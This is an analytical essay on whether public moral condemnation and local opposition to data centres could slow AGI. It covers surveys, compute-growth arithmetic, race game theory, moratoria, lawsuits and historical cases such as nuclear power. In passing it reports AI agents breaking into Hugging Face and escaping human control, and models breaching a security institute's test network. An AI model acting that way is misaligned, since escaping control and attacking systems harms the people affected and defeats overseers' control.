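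Two of its findings support Miller's argument. A single underlying attitude explained people's answers about different uses better than separate opinions about each one did, so someone who condemns AI art is more likely to condemn AI companions as well. This is some evidence for his claim that moral disapproval spreads. The researchers also gave participants a task 75 and 573 days later in which using AI would have benefited them. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) in earlier moralisation went with a 42% fall in AI use, so the answers do predict behaviour. But that behaviour was people's own use of AI, which is very different from refusing to serve someone who builds it.

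Objections to AI at work are mostly practical. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations, to separate objections that fade as AI improves from those that don't. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that people accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations with AI as it is now, and in 58% if AI became better and cheaper than a person. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists clergy, childcare workers and therapists among the jobs people would keep from AI however well it performed.

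This counts against Miller's first trigger. If people object to automation mainly because AI does the work badly, better AI should weaken the objection. But respondents were judging occupations in general, and an accountant may accept that AI could do accounting and still be furious when it replaces her.

There is also little evidence that people punish one another for involvement with AI. A colleague who relies heavily on a chatbot might seem resourceful or lazy, but laziness is a much milder charge than the one Miller has in mind, and it applies to users of AI, not its developers.

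Researchers could measure condemnation of AGI better by separating objections of principle from fear of the consequences. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measures principled opposition to autonomous weapons with statements such as one calling their use morally unacceptable. It notes that measuring opposition based on consequences would require questions that vary the weapons' performance, legality or harm to civilians. A survey on AGI could similarly ask whether building it would be wrong if the risk of extinction were 10%, 1% or zero. It could then ask whether respondents would rent a flat to someone who worked on AGI.

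### How much time a backlash could buy

Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective computing, which is the amount of computation multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If effective computing grows fourfold every year, reaching that level takes log 1,000 divided by log 4, or about 5.0 years. If a backlash cuts growth to threefold a year, it takes log 1,000 divided by log 3, or about 6.3 years. These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows how much computing AGI needs or whether computing is the main obstacle.

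The timing of the backlash makes a large difference:

| Backlash begins | AGI arrives if growth falls to threefold | Delay | AGI arrives if growth falls to twofold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | after 6.3 years | 1.3 years | after 10.0 years | 5.0 years |
| In 2 years | after 5.8 years | 0.8 years | after 8.0 years | 3.0 years |
| In 4 years | after 5.2 years | 0.3 years | after 6.0 years | 1.0 year |

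After four years of fourfold annual growth, developers would have 256 times today's effective computing and need less than another fourfold increase to reach AGI. A backlash that started then could slow only about the last year of progress. Cutting growth from fourfold to threefold a year would stretch each remaining year of progress to about 15 months, so a later backlash would delay AGI less.

Miller's claim was about 2043, which is 16 years away. For the 1,000-fold increase to take that long, growth would have to fall immediately to about 1.5-fold a year. If the backlash began in four years, growth would have to fall to about 12% a year and stay there, which is close to a standstill compared with the example's fourfold growth. His case is much easier to make if AGI is further off. If AGI needed a million times today's effective computing, a fall from fourfold to threefold annual growth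 now would delay it by 2.6 years instead of 1.3, and campaigners would have another five years to start.

A complete one-year halt to AI development, by contrast, would delay AGI by a year no matter when it happened, as long as it came before AGI. In practice the delay would be shorter, because chipmakers would keep improving chips and researchers would keep having ideas during the halt.

Miller expected the backlash from job losses to come by some time between 2028 and 2043. In the example, AGI arrives around the end of 2031, so much of the anger could come too late to slow it. One forum reader worried in 2023 that there would be too little time between people realising that AI was about to take everyone's jobs and AI being able to do so. If AI also speeds up AI research, growth would accelerate towards the end, leaving even less time.

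A short delay could still be useful. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complains that people treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all. Whether an extra year would be useful depends on what people would do with it.

### Anger at narrow AI

One of Miller's readers doubted that the public would direct its anger at frontier research, the main source of extinction risk. Most of the triggers in Miller's essay involve people misusing narrow AI. A law against deepfake pornography could satisfy an outraged public without affecting how companies train their most powerful models.

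Miller could point to his fourth step, in which disgust at one part of a company spreads to the rest. The evidence that people have a single moral attitude to AI gives this some support. The distinction between narrow and frontier AI has also become less useful since 2023, because frontier companies sell the chatbots that people get angry about, and lost sales would leave them less money for research.

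But legislators tend to write laws about particular harms, and such laws can help the wrong companies. In another of Klee's examples, a politician uses AI to fill the internet with propaganda, and the resulting rules are so burdensome that only universities and big corporations can comply. Big corporations have turned out to be the ones trying hardest to build AGI, although Klee assumed that they and universities would be too cautious to build anything like it.

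### Rivals who carry on

Slowing AI in one country might let another country win. Grace takes this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander and replies that people who call the situation an arms race have often not worked out what game they are in. She compares three simple games between two sides. In the first, a side that builds AI loses one unit, but takes ten from the other side if it builds alone. In the second, any building destroys everything, and each side loses ten units. In the third, any building has a 50% chance of doing this.

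| What happens | Your payoff in an arms race | If building means certain doom | If building means a 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

Regardless of what its rival does, each side does better by building AGI in the arms race, and by not building it if doom is certain. If the chance of doom is 50%, each side does best by copying its rival, so both can safely hold back as long as each trusts the other to do the same.

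Grace chose the payoffs for convenience, and the result depends on them. With her numbers, holding back is stable only if the chance of doom is above 45%, far higher than the 5% that the median AI researcher gave in 2023. But in her game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is ten times worse, the threshold falls to about 8%.

The case for stopping alone is weaker in this game. If its rival is going to build anyway, a country does better by building too unless the chance of doom exceeds 90%, however bad extinction would be, because it faces the same danger either way. (The game assumes that a second builder adds no danger, which is doubtful if racing makes both sides careless.) A moral backlash in one country would therefore give its government little reason to stop by itself, though it might help by convincing the rival that the country really would hold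 back.

In a more detailed model, Grace lets each side divide its effort between safety and speed, and assumes that half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In her example, unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival cares only about speed. The best response is then to put all effort into safety and let the rival win. She claims only that the model is better than the intuition that a country must always race, not that it is good.

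She also thinks people can hold back without a treaty. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress, for example, because it would look odd, even though nobody enforces a ban on it. If people broadly condemn AI progress, "this will trickle into myriad decisions: job choices, lab policies, national laws". Governments might also adopt similar rules independently, because none wants to lose power to machines. Klee makes this argument about China, whose government has accepted large economic losses to keep control of the population. If Western officials began to fear that AI could escape their control, he expects Chinese officials would take the idea very seriously.

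Miller replied in 2023 that only the United States mattered much in AGI development, so American companies could end the race by stopping. That argument weakens as other countries catch up. Another forum reader thought governments might publicly ban AI research and continue it in secret. The stigma Miller proposed would have much less effect on a secret military laboratory, which doesn't need ethical investors and whose staff can't tell their neighbours what they do. Klee thought military control would slow AI down anyway, and the slow development of the F-35 fighter jet gives that view some support.

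### Careful researchers and careful firms

Alexander also objected that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, leaving reckless ones to reach AGI first. The same could happen within a company. Suppose that 20 of its 100 researchers are unusually careful, and that stigma drives out ten of them but only eight of the other 80. With 18% fewer researchers, the company will probably work more slowly, but the share who are unusually careful will have fallen from 20% to 12%.

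Miller expects researchers of every kind to leave, because they are used to high status and have never had to develop thick skins. Yet he also says that the people who stayed in fields such as behaviour genetics after decades of stigma were unusually disagreeable and hard to shame. If the same happened in AI, AGI would be left to the people who care least about what the public thinks, which is very close to what Alexander feared.

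Grace's better reply is that a careful company gains very little by winning the race if it doesn't know how to control its AI, so it may not be worth protecting from criticism. She also points out that many AI researchers themselves think the technology is dangerous and might welcome pressure to slow down.

How campaigners express their condemnation could affect which employees leave AI companies. After Miller called for people to denounce AI developers as evil, several readers proposed condemning the work rather than the person, so that developers could more easily change their minds and resign. Miller replied that years of politeness had achieved nothing. An OpenAI employee who works on alignment said in the discussion that some participants' comparisons with Nazis did not make him want to talk to the people who made them. This is only one person's reaction, but campaigners would want employees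 like him to listen.

### Industries that survive stigma

One of Miller's critics argued that mild disapproval has little effect when there is money to be made, pointing out that pornography has long carried some stigma and remains a large industry. He thought the stigma against AI would have to be about as strong as the one against incest to have much effect.

Miller replied that pornography is cheap to make. A few people with a camera and a rented house can do it, so there is no single point at which disapproval could stop them. Frontier AI needs vast amounts of money, specialised chips, data centres and hundreds of skilled staff, and a company can't assemble these without dealing with banks, suppliers and governments. This is probably his best answer to any of the objections, and it gets stronger as training becomes more expensive. It would fail if AGI turned out to need much less computing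 than people expect.

Another reader suggested cybercrime, which requires more skill than pornography and carries more stigma, but still flourishes where governments tolerate it. This example is a problem for Miller's argument because AI companies might get much more than tolerance. A government that sees AI as essential to national security could provide the money and buildings itself.

The benefits of AI may also make it harder to stigmatise. When a reader raised the enormous potential benefits of AGI, Miller answered that these were speculative, and that people stop believing in the benefits of something once they think it is evil. That may be true of AGI, which nobody has used, but it is less plausible for chatbots, which most of their users already find helpful.

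### A majority that knows it is one

Condemnation can also backfire on the people who express it. One reader compared AI developers with meat-eaters to argue that stigma works only after most people agree. In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, he said, social disapproval does discourage eating meat, but where hardly anyone is vegetarian, a person who calls meat-eaters murderers mainly damages his own reputation.

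Another reader thought AI would be easier to condemn than meat. Almost everyone eats meat, so condemning it means condemning one's family and friends, whereas very few people work on AGI. This contrast holds better for researchers than for the wider industry, since many people now use AI and might not like being told that it is evil.

Miller replied that most people already agree with him but don't know that they are in the majority. He cited surveys in which most people had serious concerns about AI risks. On his account, this agreement is not yet what game theorists call common knowledge, which is a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. A landlord who privately disapproves of AI research might turn a researcher away only if she expects other people to back her up. Miller concluded that the real problem was making people aware of how many others agreed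 with them, because a majority has to know that it is one before it can stigmatise AI developers. If campaigners managed that, they could set off a preference cascade.

But those polls measured concern, and a person can worry about a danger without thinking anyone has done wrong. Elsey and Moss's 2023 poll also gave no sign of a hidden majority. A majority might condemn superintelligence if asked about it in moral terms. However, the Wisconsin survey found that nearly three-quarters of Americans did not agree that creating AI in general was wrong regardless of its benefits. If that became common knowledge, the landlord would learn that most people did not share her view.

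## Where opposition has and has not restricted AI development

Miller expected landlords, bankers and caterers to turn AI developers away because they thought the work was wicked. The opposition that most clearly harmed the industry in 2025 and 2026 came from people who didn't want data centres near their homes. They stopped some construction, but their complaints were mostly about water and electricity, so their opposition is weak evidence for Miller's theory.

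### How much construction opponents have stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI company 10a Labs, tracks local opposition to data centres in the United States. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. The Next Web's headline, *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026), left out the delays, though a delayed data centre may open only a few months late.

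For 2026, Data Center Watch publishes only the combined total for blocked and delayed projects and sells the project-level data. Other figures suggest that opponents blocked between a quarter and a half of these projects outright. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones over two years, so 28% of the total was blocked. Fortune (2026) reported more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026, or just over a quarter of the 75 projects. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition during the year. If those shares hold for the first quarter, opponents blocked roughly $37 billion to $65 billion of construction and delayed the rest.

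Later counts show different trends. Data Center Watch's total roughly halved in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But Heatmap's figures show cancellations speeding up, reaching $260 billion in the first nine months of the year, half of it in the last three. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a much lower figure for those three months, from the climate company Relae.

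| Period | Tracker | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Heatmap | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |
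| July to September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's and Relae's figures may differ so much partly because only about 60% of projects disclose their expected costs, so the trackers have to estimate the rest or omit them. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts Relae's total since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a misprint for $271 billion.

According to Relae, local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects and used zoning bans to stop four more, and developers withdrew the other five. Withdrawals often have mixed causes. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a developer that dropped plans for a 250-megawatt data centre in Wake County, North Carolina. The developer blamed changes to the zoning rules, but residents had also petitioned and protested.

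None of these totals measures how many developers moved a cancelled project elsewhere. If a company loses a site in one county and builds the same thing 50 miles away, it has lost time and legal fees, but the trackers still count the full value of the first site. Some projects also go ahead despite opposition. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but Fortune reports that construction began a few weeks later.

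### Compared with everything the industry plans to build

Heatmap News compares its figure of $260 billion for cancelled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. The first figure is about a third of the second, but a project's price can cover several years of building, while the $800 billion is for a single year. Some of the cancelled projects also belong to other companies.

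Electricity demand is a better measure of how much opponents have stopped. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that the 25 projects opponents stopped in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 gigawatts. That is about 4% of the 106 gigawatts analysts expect American data centres to need by 2035.

In Texas alone, developers have asked to connect projects that would draw more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state grid's record peak demand. About 90% of new requests come from data centres. Most of this can't be built any time soon, even without local opposition, so a proposal that opponents defeat might never have been built anyway.

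Local opposition is only one reason data centres open late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late. Sightline blamed shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local opposition. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) cites another firm's guess of about half and calls access to electricity a big reason. These causes overlap, because residents who stop a power line also create a power shortage. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the delay opponents caused.

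### Governors and moratoria

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered the state's electricity regulator and grid operator to stop approving data centres until they had audited the proposals. Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reports that nearly 2,000 proposals were waiting for a connection. Abbott said he gave the order because some data centres had failed to answer a survey about their water and power use.

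Governor Abbott's order to pause data centre approvals in Texas turned out to be narrower than it sounded. By 14 August the audit covered up to 300 projects, several of which the grid operator had already planned to audit (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). Many other projects were not covered, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The pause did not hold up the 335 data centres already running in Texas, because they were not waiting for a connection.

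Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centers, but officials resumed issuing them in November, after he had lost his bid for re-election (Foxhall 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The grid operator hoped to finish its audit by December (Walton 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). If it does, the main effect on projects that pass will be a delay of about four months.

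Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also moved against data centres that summer. *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt* (Moran, 2026) describes added restrictions on construction there, but no general stoppage. Lichtenberg points out that both governors had earlier welcomed the industry. Their change of direction is therefore fairly good evidence of public pressure.

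New York went further, pausing new data centres of more than 50 megawatts for a year (Industrial Info (2026)). Maine was nearly first, when its legislature passed a pause on data centres drawing 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project in the town of Jay that had local support. She did sign a law denying data centres state tax incentives. A proposed moratorium in Oklahoma also failed.

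Many towns and counties have acted before anyone proposed a data centre there. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists Independence County in Arkansas, which banned new data centres through 2031 because of its limited water supply, and Superior in Wisconsin, which imposed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town. In September, the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. That vote may matter more than most because Virginia is the country's largest market for data centres.

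Nearly all these measures are temporary and apply only to future construction, so a company can often wait or build in another state. Companies would have fewer places to build if more states copied New York, and they would have none in the United States if Congress passed the national moratorium that some leading House Democrats called for in November. Developers have begun to sue local governments over their bans, including in Hill County, Texas (TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026)).

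### Why people object to data centres

Residents who oppose data centers complain most often about water. They raised it in more than 40% of the disputes Heatmap reviewed, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Energy use, electricity prices and noise were also common complaints. Data Center Watch's first report adds property values and green space to the list, and Denning adds AI's threat to jobs, but none of these sources mentions extinction.

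Democrats and Republicans oppose data centres for somewhat different reasons. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, told Rogelberg that Democrats object to environmental damage, while Republicans object to secrecy, higher bills and changes to an area's character. They can still vote the same way on a zoning application. This gives opponents of data centres a broader coalition than campaigners against AI extinction risk have, now that many more liberals than conservatives worry about AI ending humanity.

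People who oppose data centres may not give all their reasons. A planning board can refuse a data centre because it would be noisy, but it can hardly refuse one because a superintelligence might kill everyone, so an objector who fears both has good reason to talk about the noise. Some people oppose both AI and data centres. In October, protesters against AI and data centres gathered at City Hall in New York before a council hearing on AI safety. The Associated Press described those holding signs for restrictions on AI as "a small group".

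The timing of the backlash also makes fear of extinction an unlikely cause. Lichtenberg reports that three pollsters found opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and Coxon left Anthropic. Fear of extinction may have brought new people to an existing movement. But in a recent poll he cites, 77% of respondents worried about their electricity rates, and low enough rates might satisfy many of them.

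### Money and suppliers

On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, from The Next Web. By 4 December it had fallen slightly further, according to Xinhua, the Chinese news agency. Chip companies' shares did worse, with a Wall Street index of them losing a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported.

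Reporters linked the fall partly to politics. The Reuters article *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* listed three worries among investors: how AI companies would finance their spending, whether that spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory would slow the construction of data centres. Only the third relates to public opposition. Nobody seems to have estimated how much of the fall it explains, and one day's prices aren't enough to separate its effect from that of the other two.

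Comparing companies would give better evidence. If investors mainly feared restrictions on American sites, shares in a company that planned to build most of its data centres in the United States should have fallen more than shares in a similar company building abroad. If investors mainly doubted that AI would ever be profitable, both should have fallen about equally.

A lower share price can slow research only indirectly, by making it more expensive to raise money. A company that can't raise enough will eventually have to buy fewer chips. Whether any company has cut its plans since November won't be clear until it reports on the last quarter of the year.

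This financial pressure also differs from the kind Miller imagined, in which investors would sell because they were ashamed to own AI shares. The investors in Reuters' account were afraid of losing money, and would presumably buy again if they expected to make some.

Suppliers don't seem ashamed to sell to AI companies either. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity, as Android Authority reported in December. Chipmakers are selling so much to AI companies that phones and computers are becoming more expensive.

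### Talent

There seem to be no published figures showing that stigma has reduced applications to AI companies or driven staff out. The evidence consists of individual cases. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or collective statement since 2023, which is very few for an industry with thousands of researchers. These people also left or spoke up because of their own beliefs about the danger, rather than because their friends disapproved.

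Students might be a better group to study for stigma against working in AI, since they haven't yet chosen a career. In June 2026 hundreds of them walked out of Stanford University's graduation ceremony to protest against a speech by Google's chief executive. But Fortune reported in its headline that "It wasn't all about AI", and the students who walked out may still apply for jobs at AI companies.

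Pay could be another clue. If many researchers thought working on AGI was shameful, AI companies would have to pay them more than other employers did for equally difficult work, much as tobacco companies might have to pay a good lawyer extra. High salaries alone wouldn't prove that researchers felt this way, because companies also bid for the same few people. A researcher could ask people who had turned down offers whether disapproval from family or friends was one of their reasons.

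Losing staff may now slow an AI company less than it would have when Miller wrote in 2023, because AI systems do a growing share of the programming and research at the leading companies. A company that loses ten engineers may be able to replace some of their work with computing power.

### Bills, inquiries and lawsuits

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the boldest proposal in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes it, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Other Democrats want less drastic measures. Senator Chris Van Hollen, quoted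 in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a testing regime.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can investigate AI companies under existing law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

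Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says that it has industry-leading protections for young users. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

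| Action | What it could compel | Effect by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's bill | An end to work on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | None, because Congress hasn't passed it |
| FTC inquiry | Documents and testimony now, and possibly changes to business practices later | Legal work for the companies, but no known order to change a model |
| Suit by eight states | Payments, and changes to how OpenAI presents ChatGPT and protects its users | No ruling yet |
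| California's suit | Payments, and stricter safeguards when OpenAI builds and tests AI | No ruling yet |

Of the four, only the bill directly targets the development of more powerful AI. Even if the eight states won everything they asked for, OpenAI would have to treat teenagers better but could still train any model it liked. California's case is more closely related to the fear of extinction because it concerns agents that escaped human control. A ruling against OpenAI could make every company test such agents more cautiously, which would take more time.

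The government may be able to hold back a model without public opposition. In June, Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn argued that a decision about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models meant the United States had a licensing regime for the most advanced AI but didn't want to admit it. Officials could use such a power in response to public demand or for entirely different reasons, so a delay to a model would not by itself be evidence of a backlash.

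### Trump, China and the industry's defenders

President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. He could veto the Sanders and Casar bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress. While he is in office, supporters would therefore need many Republican votes. Those votes seem hard to get because Republicans are less likely than Democrats to think AI is moving too fast and more likely to consider competition with China highly important.

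The argument that the US must develop AI because China is doing so doesn't persuade everyone. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained to the Associated Press about the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". In the same poll, two-thirds of American adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in November and, according to Trump, agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. Trump gave no details, but an agreement that both countries could verify would weaken the case for racing.

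Some of the industry's defenders say China is behind the opposition. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion data centre project in Utah, has claimed that national campaign groups receive money from Chinese entities, and Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing". Experts who spoke to Fortune said there was little evidence of this and that the movement was organic. Many planning boards are worried about their own wells, a local concern that a foreign campaign is unlikely to have created.

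Technology companies and investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who want strict rules for AI. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. It is hard to say what effect either sum has had. Spending may influence politicians more on AI than on abortion or taxes, because few voters choose a candidate based on AI policy and a politician can change position on it without losing many votes.

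The industry has had less success at making people like data centres. Lichtenberg cites Politico's report that some technology leaders privately feared a "lasting political crisis" that could stretch into 2028. Data Center Watch counted 17 ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 elections, though it found little evidence that the issue consistently decides who wins.

### Violence

A few opponents have turned to violence. In April 2026 someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note saying "No data centers". Days later a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

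Miller thought activists would lose their moral advantage if they used violence. No published study seems to have tested whether these attacks changed support for slowing AI. In September, Lichtenberg cited polls in which at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre near them, so the attacks evidently hadn't discredited opposition to data centres. They could have done more harm to the smaller movement against AGI, whose members are easier to portray as fanatics. A pollster could test this by telling half of a sample about the attack on Altman's house before asking everyone whether AI development should slow down.

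### Whether frontier development has slowed

No one has measured a slowdown in the development of the most advanced AI that can be attributed to public opposition. The available evidence, such as the finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace in a year, suggests that development is still speeding up. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. Even the institute's small, weakly defended network had gone unbeaten until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat it.

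Opposition could still have slowed the companies without anyone noticing, because nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it. As a rough estimate, if effective computing grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier example of a backlash, a company left with 10% less than it would otherwise have had would be delayed by log(1 ÷ 0.9) divided by log 4 years, or about four weeks. A company left with a third less would be delayed by about three and a half months. The true loss of computing is probably smaller than a third, since most of the stopped projects would not have opened yet, and a company short of computing can prioritize training over other work.

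Under Amodei's September proposal for slowing down, Anthropic would set its own pace. The Associated Press reported in October that leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to ask for rules that would bind them all and to keep its current pace until those rules take effect.

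If the companies do slow down, it will be hard to tell how much public pressure contributed. Amodei wrote his essay within days of Coxon's posts, when politicians in both parties were expressing alarm, and he may have wanted to act before they did. But he opened it with the summer's cyber incidents and self-improving AI, which would have worried a careful executive even if no voter had heard of them. It is also unclear whether public pressure led the companies to hint in November that they might delay releases, since models that are hard to control are a reason for caution regardless of public opinion.

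The order of events could help show whether a company delayed a model because of a safety test or because of public pressure. If the model failed the test and the company would have released it had it passed, the test is the more likely cause. Public pressure is the better explanation when a company delays a model that passed, just after losing a lawsuit or a vote in Congress. Outsiders would need to see the test results and their dates to tell which happened.

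Anyone judging whether a backlash had slowed AI development would also need to know what companies do with the models they don't release. If a company kept its best models for internal use, the public would see fewer new products and might think the backlash had worked, even though the company was using those models to build the next ones.

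## What earlier technologies show about public opposition

Public opposition to AI is too new to show what it will achieve, but some older disputes over technology have gone on long enough to have results. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops, human cloning and chemical weapons are often cited as examples. Grace lists all four among technologies that worries about safety or ethics seem to have slowed, though she calls the list guesswork and wonders whether chemical weapons just aren't useful. Her doubt applies to some of the others too, because high costs or a lack of customers can stop a technology that people also oppose.

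### Nuclear power in the United States

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, but that September 200,000 people protested against nuclear power in New York City, according to Klee. Klee calls the accident a decisive turning point for the industry, but government figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* suggest that the turning point came earlier.

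| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 to 1971 | 109 | 0 |
| 1972 to 1974 | 108 | 16 |
| 1975 to 1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979 to 1982 | 0 | 48 |
| 1983 to 2003 | 0 | 23 |

US utilities ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973 and two in 1978. New orders had almost stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and 43% of the cancellations had already happened.

Much of the explanation is that people needed less electricity than utilities had expected. Before the 1973 oil embargo, utilities planned for demand to grow by about 7% a year, which doubles it in ten years. By the early 1980s, they expected growth of between 1.8% and 4.2%. At 3% a year, demand grows by about a third in ten years, so there may be no customers for the power from a half-built reactor.

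The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examines why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and changing or uncertain regulation to 37, though regulation was never the only reason. In 18 cases other sources of power had become more attractive, and state authorities refused permission for six reactors. These reasons overlap, and most come from the utilities themselves. A utility would presumably rather blame regulators than its own bad forecast, which makes the demand figure more believable.

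Opponents may still have contributed to many more than six cancellations, because delay is expensive. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 15% would pay $150 million in interest for each extra year that hearings or lawsuits kept its reactor from opening, and it might then cite financing as its reason for cancelling. Utilities also cancelled 39 fossil fuel plants, but these would have had only about a fifth of the cancelled reactors' total capacity. Weak demand therefore can't fully explain the reactor cancellations, unless utilities had planned far fewer fossil fuel plants to begin with.

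Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman, who study energy costs, conclude in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that demand, interest rates, the industry's structural problems and new competitors together did more than the accident to slow American nuclear power. They add that nobody will probably ever know the exact shares. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the number of operable reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990 as utilities finished plants they had already started.

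The accident may do more to explain why orders never recovered. Klee notes that between 1979 and 2012, regulators authorised no new reactors while electricity sales roughly doubled. Weak demand in the 1970s can't explain three decades without new authorisations, though a 1978 law had also opened the market to cheaper competitors.

Most of the opposition to nuclear power was practical, concerned with radiation, waste and cost, and it worked through the legal approval process. In 1976, three years before the Three Mile Island accident, California decided to approve no new nuclear sites until the waste problem was solved. Utilities could burn coal or gas instead. Demand is now growing again, partly because of AI. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island is due to restart in 2027, and Data Center Frontier's *Nuclear Momentum Meets the Megawatt Test* calls it the clearest example of data centre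 demand helping to revive a retired reactor. Canary Media (2026) reports that another company has begun building a small nuclear plant in Tennessee to supply Google.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

*Efficacy of AI Activism*, a review of past protest movements, found no accident in which GM crops had harmed anyone, so European campaigners against the crops had no equivalent of Three Mile Island. But they had been organising since the 1980s and were ready to use events in 1997 and 1998 that drew attention to the issue. It also helped that the British government had recently had to admit that beef it had called safe could give people a fatal brain disease.

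Opposition to GM food is the closest of the four cases to the backlash Miller predicted, since most French and German opponents say no benefit would change their minds. The opposition also affected businesses before it affected the law. Protests led large food retailers to remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, as Murphy and Levidow write in the *Introduction* to a book on the dispute. A handful of supermarket chains buy food for millions of people, so farmers have little reason to plant a crop the chains refuse, and seed companies have little reason to test it.

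In June 1999 several European environment ministers agreed to block new approvals of biotech products. A World Trade Organization panel later found that this unofficial moratorium lasted until August 2003 (USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* summarises the ruling).

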